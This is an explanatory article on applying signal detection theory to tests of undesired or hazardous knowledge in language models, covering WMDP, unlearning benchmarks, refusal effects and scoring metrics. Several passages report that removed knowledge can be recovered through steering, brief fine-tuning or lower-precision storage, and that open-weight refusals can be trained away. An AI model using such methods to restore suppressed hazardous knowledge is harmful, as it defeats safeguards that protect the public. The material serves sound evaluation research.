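# Separating discrimination from response bias when testing AI models for undesired knowledge

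## What a test for undesired knowledge has to show

Language models pick up some information from their training text that they should not hold or reveal, such as hazardous technical facts, personal data and protected text. Developers and outside auditors test for this undesired knowledge by giving a model questions or statements and counting its right answers. That count reflects both discrimination, which is how well the model's answers separate true statements from false ones, and response bias, which is a tendency to give one kind of answer regardless of the truth.

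Take an invented test of 100 statements about capital cities, 90 of them true. Model A knows most of its geography. It answers yes to 81 of the 90 true statements and no to 9 of the 10 false ones, so it gets 90 right. Model B answers yes to everything. It also gets 90 right, and a tester who reports only "90% correct" has no way to tell the two apart. The four possible outcomes of a yes/no test do tell them apart:

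| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | Hit (A: 81, B: 90) | Miss (A: 9, B: 0) |
| Statement is false | False alarm (A: 1, B: 10) | Correct rejection (A: 9, B: 0) |

Model A says yes to 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. Model B says yes to all of both, so its answers carry no information about which statements are true. The tester can see this only by including false statements. On true statements alone, Model B would score 100% and Model A 90%, even though only Model A distinguishes true statements from false ones. With equal numbers of true and false statements, Model B would score 50%, but a milder bias towards yes or no would still distort the percentage. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tests of memory and perception, accounts for this bias by measuring discrimination (d') and response bias (the criterion)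 separately, and by plotting hits (yes to true statements) against false alarms (yes to false ones) in an ROC curve.

### Who tests, and why

Companies test for hazardous knowledge before they release a model. A release is hardest to undo for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Meta's Code World Model, for example, is an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters for writing and reasoning about code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares it with three open models already in circulation and concludes that it adds no frontier risk beyond theirs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same kind of argument for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, after comparing its biology scores with those of twelve other open models.

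Both arguments rely on comparing models, so scores need to mean the same thing from one model to the next. Formatting errors can undermine this. Some models in Reflection AI's tests copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template into their replies, and the scoring program would have treated clear answers as missing if the company had not removed the sign. Meta found that its own model and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes formatted multiple-choice answers wrongly, so it used a language model to extract the intended choice. Left uncorrected, either error would have lowered a model's biology score for reasons unrelated to biology.

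Developers also test to check whether their own attempts to remove knowledge worked. Some delete documents from the data before training, and a low score afterwards is their evidence that the filter worked. The test has to cover the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from Beam's training data but left filters for individual harms to future models, so Beam's biology scores don't test a biology filter. Other developers try to remove knowledge after training and then test whether it is gone.

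Privacy audits concern a particular person rather than a subject area. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, so an auditor may need to find out whether one person's record still affects a model's behavior. Copyright holders ask much the same question about their texts.

### The WMDP benchmark

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced what has become the standard public example of such a test. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing earns 25%. (Readers may meet the figure 4,157, which comes from a preprint. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, and so does Inspect Evals' *WMDP* entry in the UK government's open library of model tests.)

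A public list of the most dangerous facts would help an attacker, so the designers instead chose questions about precursors of the dangerous knowledge, components of it, or topics close to it. Academics and technical consultants first drew up threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to complete, and then wrote questions to fit them. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The work cost more than $200,000.

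Li and colleagues checked whether a model's knowledge of the neighbouring material tracks its knowledge of the dangerous material, using 122 biology questions they had pulled from the set as too sensitive to publish. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, each scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after an attempt to remove the knowledge. This is decent evidence for the proxy in biology, though both models are now old.

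A WMDP score measures knowledge, not the ability to cause harm. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Meta's results support this view. On the cybersecurity questions, Llama 4 Maverick scored highest of four models (70.5%) and gpt-oss-120b scored lowest (61.4%). On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles with ten attempts allowed at each, Llama 4 Maverick solved the fewest (7) and gpt-oss-120b solved the most (11). None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Four models are a small sample, but these results make it hard to treat the quiz score as a stand-in for skill.

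Biology shows a similar gap. Beam had the highest score of the 13 models, 61%, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, where the expert reference score is 31%. Reflection AI gave ten novices access to a pre-launch version of Beam for a planning exercise, and nine scored zero. The company says the trial was too small for statistical significance.

Developers and researchers use WMDP in at least four ways. Meta used it to compare a new model with its peers. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists it among the tests that the company checks against its safety thresholds, and reports 90.0% on biology, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity with production safeguards switched off. For comparison, Yi-34B scored 76.3% on biology and 45.8% on cybersecurity in 2024. Scores as high as Grok's rule out the possibility that the model lacks the knowledge, but they don't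 show whether it is dangerous. xAI's conclusion that the model offers limited practical help to someone already trained therefore has to rest on other evidence.

The two remaining uses both concern removal but measure different things. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, altered the weights of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and used the fall in its WMDP accuracy as evidence of forgetting. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, did not change the weights. They added rules for when the system should refuse and counted how often it refused WMDP questions.

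### Unlearning, the retrained reference and membership inference

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. The forget set is the material to be removed. "As if it had never learned" calls for a standard of comparison, and the cleanest one is a retrained reference: a model trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the requirement as

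$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ is the retrained reference. Training involves chance, so $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the whole distribution of models that a procedure could produce. Dist is some agreed measure of distance, either between the models' parameters or between their behaviours, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

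The right score on the forget set is whatever the retrained reference gets, which need not be zero. A model that never read a particular biography may still answer some questions about its subject partly correctly, using other sources or context. A model that refuses every such question will score lower than the reference, and Yoon and colleagues count that as a failure to match it, even if the forgetting looks complete.

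Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, so many tests omit the retrained reference model. WMDP has neither a reference model nor a precisely defined forget set. Yoon and colleagues conclude that it measures the suppression of a capability, and they want researchers to stop calling this unlearning. Their objection seems right about what the evidence shows, though the term is still commonly used more broadly. TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, includes a retrained reference. It compares how the unlearned and retrained models divide probability between right and wrong answers, and it counts the unlearning as a success if a statistical test finds no significant difference. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that even a pass on such a test establishes forgetting on one fixed set of questions and gives little evidence about whether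 the information is accessible by another route.

Das and Roy's method cut Qwen3-8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%, still about 14 points above guessing, while the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. They then tried to recover the knowledge. Brief training on material from the target domain raised accuracy substantially, though some of that rise may be new learning. Steering, which means pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, also raised accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained, because steering involves no further training. Das and Roy therefore claim that their method makes the knowledge resistant to recovery, but they don't claim that it deletes the knowledge.

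Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. It tests for exposure, which is different from knowledge. A model may be unable to reproduce a phone number it was trained on, or it may answer correctly about a book it was not trained on because its training data included reviews of the book. The same four outcomes apply, with "seen" and "unseen" replacing "true" and "false", so a hit is a seen item called seen. MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, applies membership inference to the unlearned model and compares the result with that of the retrained reference to look for leaks of private data.

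### Three claims that a score may support

Testers use scores to support three claims: that a model tells true from false across a set of items, that it knows one particular fact, and that it will state that fact when asked. Evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another.

A claim about a whole set of items is the easiest to support. It requires testing the model on false items (or wrong options) as well as true ones, and comparing the results with chance. Model A's 81 hits and single false alarm support such a claim, but Model B's 90 hits do not. Most release decisions depend on such claims, because a company deciding whether to publish a model cares more about how well the model knows a subject than about any single item.

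A privacy audit often needs the narrower claim, about a single fact. Suppose both models answer yes to "Canberra is the capital of Australia". Model B would also have said yes to Sydney, so its answer is no evidence that it knows the capital. Model A's answer is better evidence, but Model A also missed nine true statements, and an auditor can't tell which ones from its total of 90. Similarly, a model's average score over ten thousand addresses is little help in determining whether it knows one woman's home address. The boundary of a single fact can also be unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

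Whether a model will state a fact when asked depends on its willingness to answer as well as its knowledge. With Pan and Wang's rules in place, Qwen3-14B refused 96.0% of WMDP's biology questions, 94.3% of the cybersecurity questions and 95.3% of the chemistry questions, against 3.3% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Pan and Wang did not change the model's parameters, so it kept whatever knowledge it had before. Li and colleagues instead took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable. This method leaves no room for a refusal, so the score cannot show how the model would respond to a user who asked the question in plain words.

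Even that method can miss knowledge that never reaches the model's output. Li and colleagues therefore trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the right answer from the internal activations of their unlearned models. They trained the probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half, where the probes did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against one simple form of hidden knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Yoon and colleagues list later studies in which a little extra training, or storing a model's parameters at lower precision, brought back material that other unlearning methods had seemed to remove.

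Reflection AI's biology results mix knowledge with willingness to answer to different degrees. On three of its four knowledge tests, the company counts any reply that does not match the reference answer as wrong, including refusals, so a model that refused would appear to lack the knowledge. On the fourth, it reports refusals separately. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions and answered 37.9% correctly, or 39.8% when refusals are excluded. This correction is small, but it would be large for a model that refused often.

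How much a refusal protects against misuse depends on who controls the model. A company that serves a model through its own website can keep the refusals in place, but people who download open weights can train them away. For those people, the model's knowledge matters far more than its tendency to refuse. Meta left this kind of retraining out of its assessment because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but it says that a fuller evaluation of offensive cyber capability would include retraining.

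## Measuring discrimination and response bias separately

Signal detection theory assumes that every yes-or-no answer depends on a graded quantity, in this case the amount of evidence a model has that a statement is true. Testers can often use the log-probability of the answer "yes" minus the log-probability of the answer "no" as a proxy for this evidence. True statements tend to score higher than false ones, but scores vary within each group because training text repeats some facts thousands of times and mentions others once, and because some falsehoods sound plausible. The score distributions for true and false statements overlap.

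The criterion is a cut-off on that axis, and the model answers yes to every statement that scores above it. The share of the true hump above the cut-off is the hit rate, H. The share of the false hump above it is the false-alarm rate, FA. Lowering the cut-off turns misses into hits and correct rejections into false alarms, so both rates rise. H can go up while FA goes down only if the humps move further apart or become narrower.

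### The formulas for d' and c

The simplest version of the theory takes both humps to be normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and uses that standard deviation as its unit. Put zero halfway between the humps. The true hump then centres on +d'/2, the false hump centres on −d'/2, and the cut-off sits at c. This gives

$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad FA = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

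where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The function z undoes Φ. It takes a proportion and returns the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion lies. So z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.98) is about 2, and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying z to both equations gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first leaves d', and adding them leaves −2c:

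$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

A d' of 0 means the model answers yes equally often to true and false statements. A c of 0 means no bias, a negative c means a bias towards yes, and a positive c means a bias towards no.

Here are three invented responders with almost the same d':

| Responder | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy (half the items true) | d' | c |
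|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 2.05 | +1.03 |

If we look only at hit rate, the lenient model seems to have about twice as much knowledge as the cautious one. Accuracy is no better as a measure, because it puts the neutral model ten points ahead and gives the other two the same score, even though the lenient model answers yes to 74% of all items and the cautious model to 26%.

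Real models show the same pattern. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models decide to act, for example by calling an outside tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. The models were about equally good at distinguishing cases that required the tool from cases that didn't, so gemma-2-9b needed to be made more willing to call it and Phi-3.5-mini less willing.

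### Rates of 0 and 1

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Model B from the capital-cities test said yes to all 90 true and all 10 false statements, so both its rates are 1. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers in each group and 1 to the number of items. Model B's rates become 90.5/91 and 10.5/11.

Those corrected rates give Model B a d' of about 0.85 instead of 0. The error occurs because the groups are unequal in size, which makes 90.5/91 closer to 1 than 10.5/11 is. With 50 true and 50 false statements, the corrected d' would be exactly 0. A tester who expects extreme answers should therefore use equal groups and report the raw counts next to any corrected d'.

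Small groups make d' imprecise even without extreme rates. Model A's d' is 2.56 with one false alarm among ten false statements. It would be about 2.1 with two false alarms and about 2.9 (after correction) with none.

### Tracing an ROC curve

One hit rate and one false-alarm rate describe a model at one cut-off. If the tester has a graded score for each statement, they can calculate both rates at every cut-off. Suppose three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and −0.3, and three false ones score 0.4, −0.8 and −1.5. The tester starts with a cut-off above every score, where both rates are 0, and lowers it past one score at a time. The first two scores belong to true statements, so the hit rate rises to 2/3 while the false-alarm rate stays at 0. Passing 0.4 raises the false-alarm rate to 1/3, passing −0.3 raises the hit rate to 1, and passing the last two scores raises the false-alarm rate to 1.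 Plotting these points with the hit rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal gives the ROC curve.

The area under this curve, the AUC, is 8/9. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Here, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. Each rate is calculated within its own group, either the true statements or the false ones, so the AUC, unlike precision, doesn't depend on the share of items that are true.

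If we add 2 to all six scores, every score is above zero, so a model that answers yes whenever the score is above zero would answer yes to every question. The order of the scores has not changed, so the AUC is still 8/9. Answer probabilities are therefore worth collecting when the answers look useless.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates near 0 or 1 would have revealed very little, but the log-odds of the two answers still varied from text to text, and Laubrock built his ROC curves from those. A uniform lean towards one answer cannot push the AUC below 0.5, which happens only if the log-odds tend to favour "AI"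 more for human texts than for AI texts.

A tester can also get graded scores by asking a model to rate its confidence and using each point on the rating scale as a cut-off. Ratings give a coarser curve. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), as cited by the independent researcher Cacioli, found that more than 78% of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. With so few distinct points, the tester has to guess the curve's shape between them.

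Under the equal-variance assumption the AUC converts to d'. The difference between a random true score and a random false score is itself normal, with mean d' and standard deviation √2, so the chance that it is positive is Φ(d'/√2). Turning this round gives

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

A d' of 2 corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. Converting AUC to d' needs its own correction for perfect scores, because an AUC of 1 would give an infinite d'. Laubrock limits the AUC to at most 1 − 1/(2m), where m is the size of the smaller group. The highest possible d' is then 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 with 748 pairs. Two models that both reach this maximum may still differ in how well they discriminate.

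### When the two spreads differ

Assuming equal spread is convenient, but the assumption often fails. In human recognition memory, where people say whether they saw a word or face earlier, scores for old items usually spread more widely than scores for new ones. Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, describe the standard explanation, that studying adds a different amount of strength to each item, but note that nobody had confirmed it. A similar explanation could apply to facts in training data, since some are repeated often and others barely appear.

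d' is meant to measure discrimination independently of the criterion, but it changes with the criterion when the two humps have unequal spread. Suppose the false hump has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true hump has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.25. A lenient criterion at −1 gives a hit rate of 0.98, a false-alarm rate of 0.84 and a d' of 1.0. With the same humps, a cautious criterion at 2 gives a hit rate of 0.34, a false-alarm rate of 0.02 and a d' of 1.6. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* gives a more extreme example, in which an observer has real but weak discrimination and d' falls to 0 when the criterion is lenient enough.

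To find out whether the spreads differ, the tester plots z(H) against z(FA) for several cut-offs. If both humps are normal, the points form a straight line, and its slope s is the standard deviation of the false scores divided by that of the true scores. A slope of 1 means equal spread. In the example above s is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The measure that allows for this is

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\big[\,z(H) - s\,z(FA)\,\big]$$

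d_a is the distance between the means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. In the example it equals 1.33 at both cut-offs, and at s = 1 it reduces to d'. It still gives the area under the curve, as AUC = Φ(d_a/√2), when both distributions are normal. Estimating s takes at least two points on the curve, so one pair of rates is not enough.

In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions had equal discrimination but different bias. A sound measure should report a significant difference in discrimination in about 5% of such experiments. Percent correct, d' and the area under the empirical ROC curve all exceeded that rate, while d_a mostly did not. They argue that every measure makes assumptions about how the data arise. Even percent correct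 assumes that a person either detects an item outright or guesses.

When AUC is computed by joining a few rating points with straight lines, it depends on response bias. This will surprise machine-learning readers, who tend to treat AUC as free of assumptions. The lines cut off part of the area under the true curve, and the amount lost depends on where the points fall, which depends on bias. Continuous log-probabilities give a point at every score, so the problem should be much smaller with them.

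### Converting forced-choice scores

A forced-choice test shows a true option next to false ones and asks which is true. If the model picks the option with the most evidence, a general willingness to say yes has no effect. With two options the expected accuracy is simply the AUC, so d' = √2·z(accuracy). With m options, the true one has to beat m − 1 false ones:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

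Here φ is the standard normal density, φ(x − d') is the density for the true option scoring x, and Φ(x)^(m−1) is the probability that all the other options score lower. No simple formula gives d' for a given accuracy, but a computer can find it almost instantly.

Das and Roy reported a drop in WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9%. On a four-option test, this corresponds to a fall in d' from about 1.2 to about 0.5. These d' values are rough because the conversion assumes that all questions are equally hard and that the model does not favor any answer letter.

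### Does a change in bias leave d' alone?

Measuring d' and c separately is of little use if language models don't behave as the theory predicts. The theory's main prediction, which is easy to test, is that anything that changes only how readily a model gives an answer should shift c and leave d' unchanged.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured discrimination and response bias separately in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, each with about 10,000 sentences or more, the models sorted sentences into two classes, such as positive or negative in tone. Some prompts warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5's criterion moved away from the risky answer every time, to below −0.6 under one warning and above 0.6 under the other. The other two models mostly did the same. Discrimination,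 measured by d', held fairly steady, with a clear change of between 13% and 41% in four of 27 comparisons. Because d' should not have changed, the 41% change is hard to dismiss, though it was an exception.

Laubrock found a similar result with smaller models by telling them what share of the texts an AI had written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model was already giving the same answer to nearly every text, so the criterion could not shift further. On average, c shifted by 1.19 and d' changed by 0.14, with no consistent direction for d'. Swapping the order in which the question named the two answers moved c by 0.78. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a difference in d' of 0.1 or 0.2 between two differently worded tests means little.

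Dong and colleagues changed the criterion by changing the weights of four open models. They steered each model towards acting by adding a fixed direction to its activations, then trained the original model to imitate the steered copy. Across six outside benchmarks, the criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score. The AUC, available for five of the benchmarks, stayed within 0.02 of its original value. This is the clearest evidence that a language model's criterion can change while its discrimination stays nearly the same.

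Their work also shows that the criterion reflects any bias in the answers, including a simple preference for the word "No". When they reworded questions so that "No" meant act, four of 16 models showed little reluctance beyond that preference, while the other 12 were still reluctant. A model's criterion on their own test was also almost uncorrelated with its criterion on the tool-calling benchmark (a correlation of −0.01). Testers should therefore not expect a criterion measured on harmless trivia to carry over to questions about pathogens.

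### Confidence in a model's own answers

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) is the fullest attempt to fit the theory to factual questions. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, along with Mistral-7B-Instruct, answered 8,000 trivia and search questions in free text. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Temperature controls randomness, and at a low setting a model nearly always picks its most probable next word. Cacioli used the average log-probability per token of each answer as the evidence, and sorted the answers into right and wrong.

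Unlike the ROC curves above, this one comes from a test with no false statements. The "signal" is a right answer from the model and the "noise" is a wrong answer from the same model, so a hit is a right answer given with confidence above the cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It measures what psychologists call type 2 discrimination, while type 1 discrimination is telling true statements from false ones.

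Type 2 AUC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This is useful for deciding which of its answers to believe, but a high AUC does not mean that the model knows much. A model that gets 10 questions in 100 right and is more confident on those 10 than on all the rest has an AUC of 1. If another model gets 99 right but is equally confident on all 100, its AUC is 0.5. An auditor looking for undesired knowledge should worry far more about the second model.

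Cacioli tested whether temperature works like a criterion, changing how readily a model commits itself without changing its discrimination, and found that it changed both. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the criterion moved and AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15, while accuracy fell, in the base Llama model's case from 59.2% of trivia questions to 33.6%. Cacioli points out that a human subject sees the same stimulus whatever the criterion, but a model may write a different answer at a new temperature, so the thing being judged changes too. AUC could rise while accuracy fell because it is a type 2 measure here, which reflects how well the log-probabilities separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones rather than how many it gets right.

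The size of that rise is in doubt. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reanalysed the same trials and added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B. A July revision corrected the scoring program, which had missed correct answers inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. In the revision, confidence was about equally informative between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0 for every model except the base Llama model, which changed more.

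The two papers also build their curves differently, which may affect the AUC more than the scoring does. The first paper sorted scores into 20 bins of equal width. At low temperatures most answers are highly probable and would fall into a few of those bins, which would hide real differences and lower the measured AUC. Cacioli reports that the AUC was robust to other ways of binning. Yet at temperature 1.0 the first paper gives Mistral an AUC of 0.713, while the second gives 0.855 for the same trials before any correction to the scoring. That gap is hard to explain unless the way the curves were built made a large difference.

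The slopes also changed in the revision. The first paper found slopes from 0.52 to 0.84, below 1 in all 42 conditions. It concluded that the evidence for right answers varies more than the evidence for wrong ones, and that this difference is larger in the instruction-tuned models than in human memory. In the revision, the trivia slopes range from 0.78 to 1.18, some below 1 and some above. Most of that change was present before the scoring correction. The first paper also contained a reason for doubt, because its two estimates of the ratio of spreads for the base Llama model, 0.78 and 1.17, cannot both be right if the distributions are normal.

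A second check, comparing d_a with AUC, fails for Mistral. The first paper calls Mistral a better discriminator than the instruction-tuned Llama because its d_a is higher (1.97 against 1.39), but its AUC is lower (0.713 against 0.773). Under the normal model, an AUC of 0.713 implies a d_a of only about 0.8. Cacioli warns that Mistral's d_a is sensitive to the binning. The paper's printed formula for d_a also attaches s to z(H), which is correct only if s is the inverse of the ratio the paper defines. Anyone using the method should compute both measures and investigate any disagreement before ranking models.

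The gap between confidence and knowledge remains after the revision. Gemma-2 had the highest accuracy on the trivia questions (62.7%) but the lowest AUC (0.760), while the base Llama model had the lowest accuracy (47.8%) and the highest AUC (0.847). On the second set of questions, accuracy did not predict how informative confidence was. In Servajean and Servajean's larger models, however, type 2 AUC rose with d' across models and tasks (a rank correlation of 0.9), because an easier task leaves more information on which to base confidence. They recommend dividing a measure called meta-d' by d'. Cacioli argues that meta-d' does not suit free-text answers because it needs a two-way decision.

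### False answers set the scale

One of Cacioli's side experiments comes closer to testing knowledge. He computed the probability that each model gives to the correct answer and to a wrong one, instead of having the models write answers. When the wrong answers were ones the model itself had produced, correct answers scored no higher in most conditions, and d_a was about 0. When the wrong answers were drawn at random from other questions, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4 for the same models and facts. A model's own mistakes are fluent and probable by construction, and log-probability rises with fluency as well as truth. Any d' therefore measures the distance between true items and a particular set of false ones, and a report that gives the number without describing the false items is incomplete.

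In the same study, Cacioli put 2,000 of the questions in four-option form. The instruction-tuned Llama got 97.5% right, Mistral 94.5% and the base model 80.4%, which convert to d' values of 3.31, 2.85 and 1.91. The conversion is more sensitive near the ceiling, so each percentage point adds about 0.15 to d' between the top two models but only about 0.07 between the lower two. Cacioli had hoped to show that forced choice and confidence ratings agree across subject areas. With only five areas and two models close to perfect, the correlations were positive but none was significant. He suggests using harder wrong options to bring accuracy down to between 70% and 85%.

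These results come from one author, who tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision. The evidence from GPT-5 makes it more likely that bias and discrimination also separate in large models, but it comes from a task in which the model sorted sentences rather than recalled facts.

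## Yes/no tests: how precision and recall go wrong

Machine-learning researchers usually summarise a yes/no test with precision, recall and F1. Recall is another name for the hit rate, and precision is the share of yes answers that are right. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall are both high. None of these formulas includes correct rejections, so a model can do well on all three without ever answering no.

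### A model that always says yes

Suppose a model answers yes to everything on a test with 100 true and 100 false statements. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. If the test instead has 180 true statements and 20 false ones, recall is still 1, but precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.95. On both tests the hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, so the answers show no discrimination between true and false statements, even though most readers would consider the second set of scores excellent.

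Only the mix of statements changed. If π is the share of statements that are true, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)\,FA}$$

When H equals FA, they cancel, leaving precision equal to π. Any model whose answers don't depend on the truth therefore has an expected precision of 0.9 on the second test. F1 does distinguish a model that tosses a coin (0.64) from one that always says yes (0.95), but only because, for such models, F1 rises with the share of yes answers.

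The mix of true and false statements affects the precision of knowledgeable models too. A model with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15 has a precision of 0.98 when 90% of the statements are true, 0.85 when half are, and 0.39 when 10% are. A user can judge from precision how far to trust a yes, but only in a setting with the same mix as the test.

### Corrected d' with unequal groups

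On the capital-cities test, the log-linear correction gave Model B a spurious d' of about 0.85 because the numbers of true and false statements were unequal. With 180 true and 20 false statements, a model that always says yes has corrected rates of 180.5/181 and 20.5/21, so its d' is 2.77 − 1.98, or about 0.8. Increasing the test to 1,800 true and 200 false statements only lowers the spurious d' to 0.64. With 20 true and 180 false statements, d' is about −0.8, which a tester could mistake for a sign that the model knows the answers but gives the opposite ones.

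The usual case for adding 0.5 rests on simulations in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995). Hautus compared the log-linear correction with a rule that changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. The log-linear correction was usually less biased, and on average it always underestimated d'. But Hautus does not discuss groups of unequal size, and the example above shows that the correction can exaggerate what a model knows when group sizes differ.

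Memory tests often have more old items than new ones, and one published correction for unequal groups comes from memory research. *Entorhinal grid-like codes for visual space during memory formation* describes a test with 96 old and 48 new images. The study split the correction roughly in proportion to group size, adding 0.7 to the hits and 0.3 to the false alarms, and twice those amounts to the respective totals. For 180 true and 20 false statements, the same approach adds 0.9 and 0.1 to the yes counts and 1.8 and 0.2 to the totals. If a model says yes to every statement, both rates become 0.995 and d' is exactly 0, as it is for any model whose raw rates are equal. The study didn't test how accurate this rule is in general, so it deserves less trust than the standard correction, which is supported by simulations.

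Unequal groups also change the highest d' a test can produce. In one experiment in *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, two conditions had different numbers of trials, so the maximum d' after correction was 3.18 in one and 1.93 in the other. Perfect performance in both would have looked like a large difference in memory.

It is better to avoid needing a correction. Hautus recommends collecting ratings instead of yes/no answers, and a language model's answer probabilities serve the same purpose. Psychologists have also advised against using d' with fewer than about 100 trials of each type, which in a yes/no test of knowledge are true statements and false statements.

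### A model that always says no

A model that answers no to everything scores 0% on true statements and 100% on false ones. If a developer has just tried to remove some knowledge and tests only with true statements, the 0% will look like complete forgetting.

Zhou (2026) reports a milder case in *FearCaut-Qwen*, which asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, to judge which buildings were unsafe after an earthquake. The model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. Its recall of 27% understates how well it could recognise damage. Its d' was 1.52, so it had useful evidence, but its criterion was 1.35, so it needed a lot of that evidence before it would call a building unsafe. When Zhou steered the model's activations in a direction associated with fear, recall rose to 76%, the criterion fell by 1.5 and d' fell by 0.5.

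The starting d' is unreliable because there were no false alarms, so its value depends on the correction used for zero counts. With one false alarm, it would have been about 1.2. The change in recall is much too large to explain that way, and false alarms also increased (to about 10 of 28, judging by the published d' and criterion), as expected if the criterion changed.

### Comparing the single-number scores

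Here are five invented responders on the test with 180 true and 20 false statements. Three know roughly the same amount but differ in how readily they say yes.

| Responder | Hits | False alarms | F1 | Balanced accuracy | H − FA | Matthews correlation | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 180 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined | 0.79 (corrected) |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined | −0.79 (corrected) |
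| Even-handed | 153 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 2.07 |
| Lenient | 171 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 2.03 |
| Cautious | 126 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 2.17 |

F1 is the worst score in the table for this purpose because it ranks the model that always answers yes above two of the three models that have some of the knowledge being tested.

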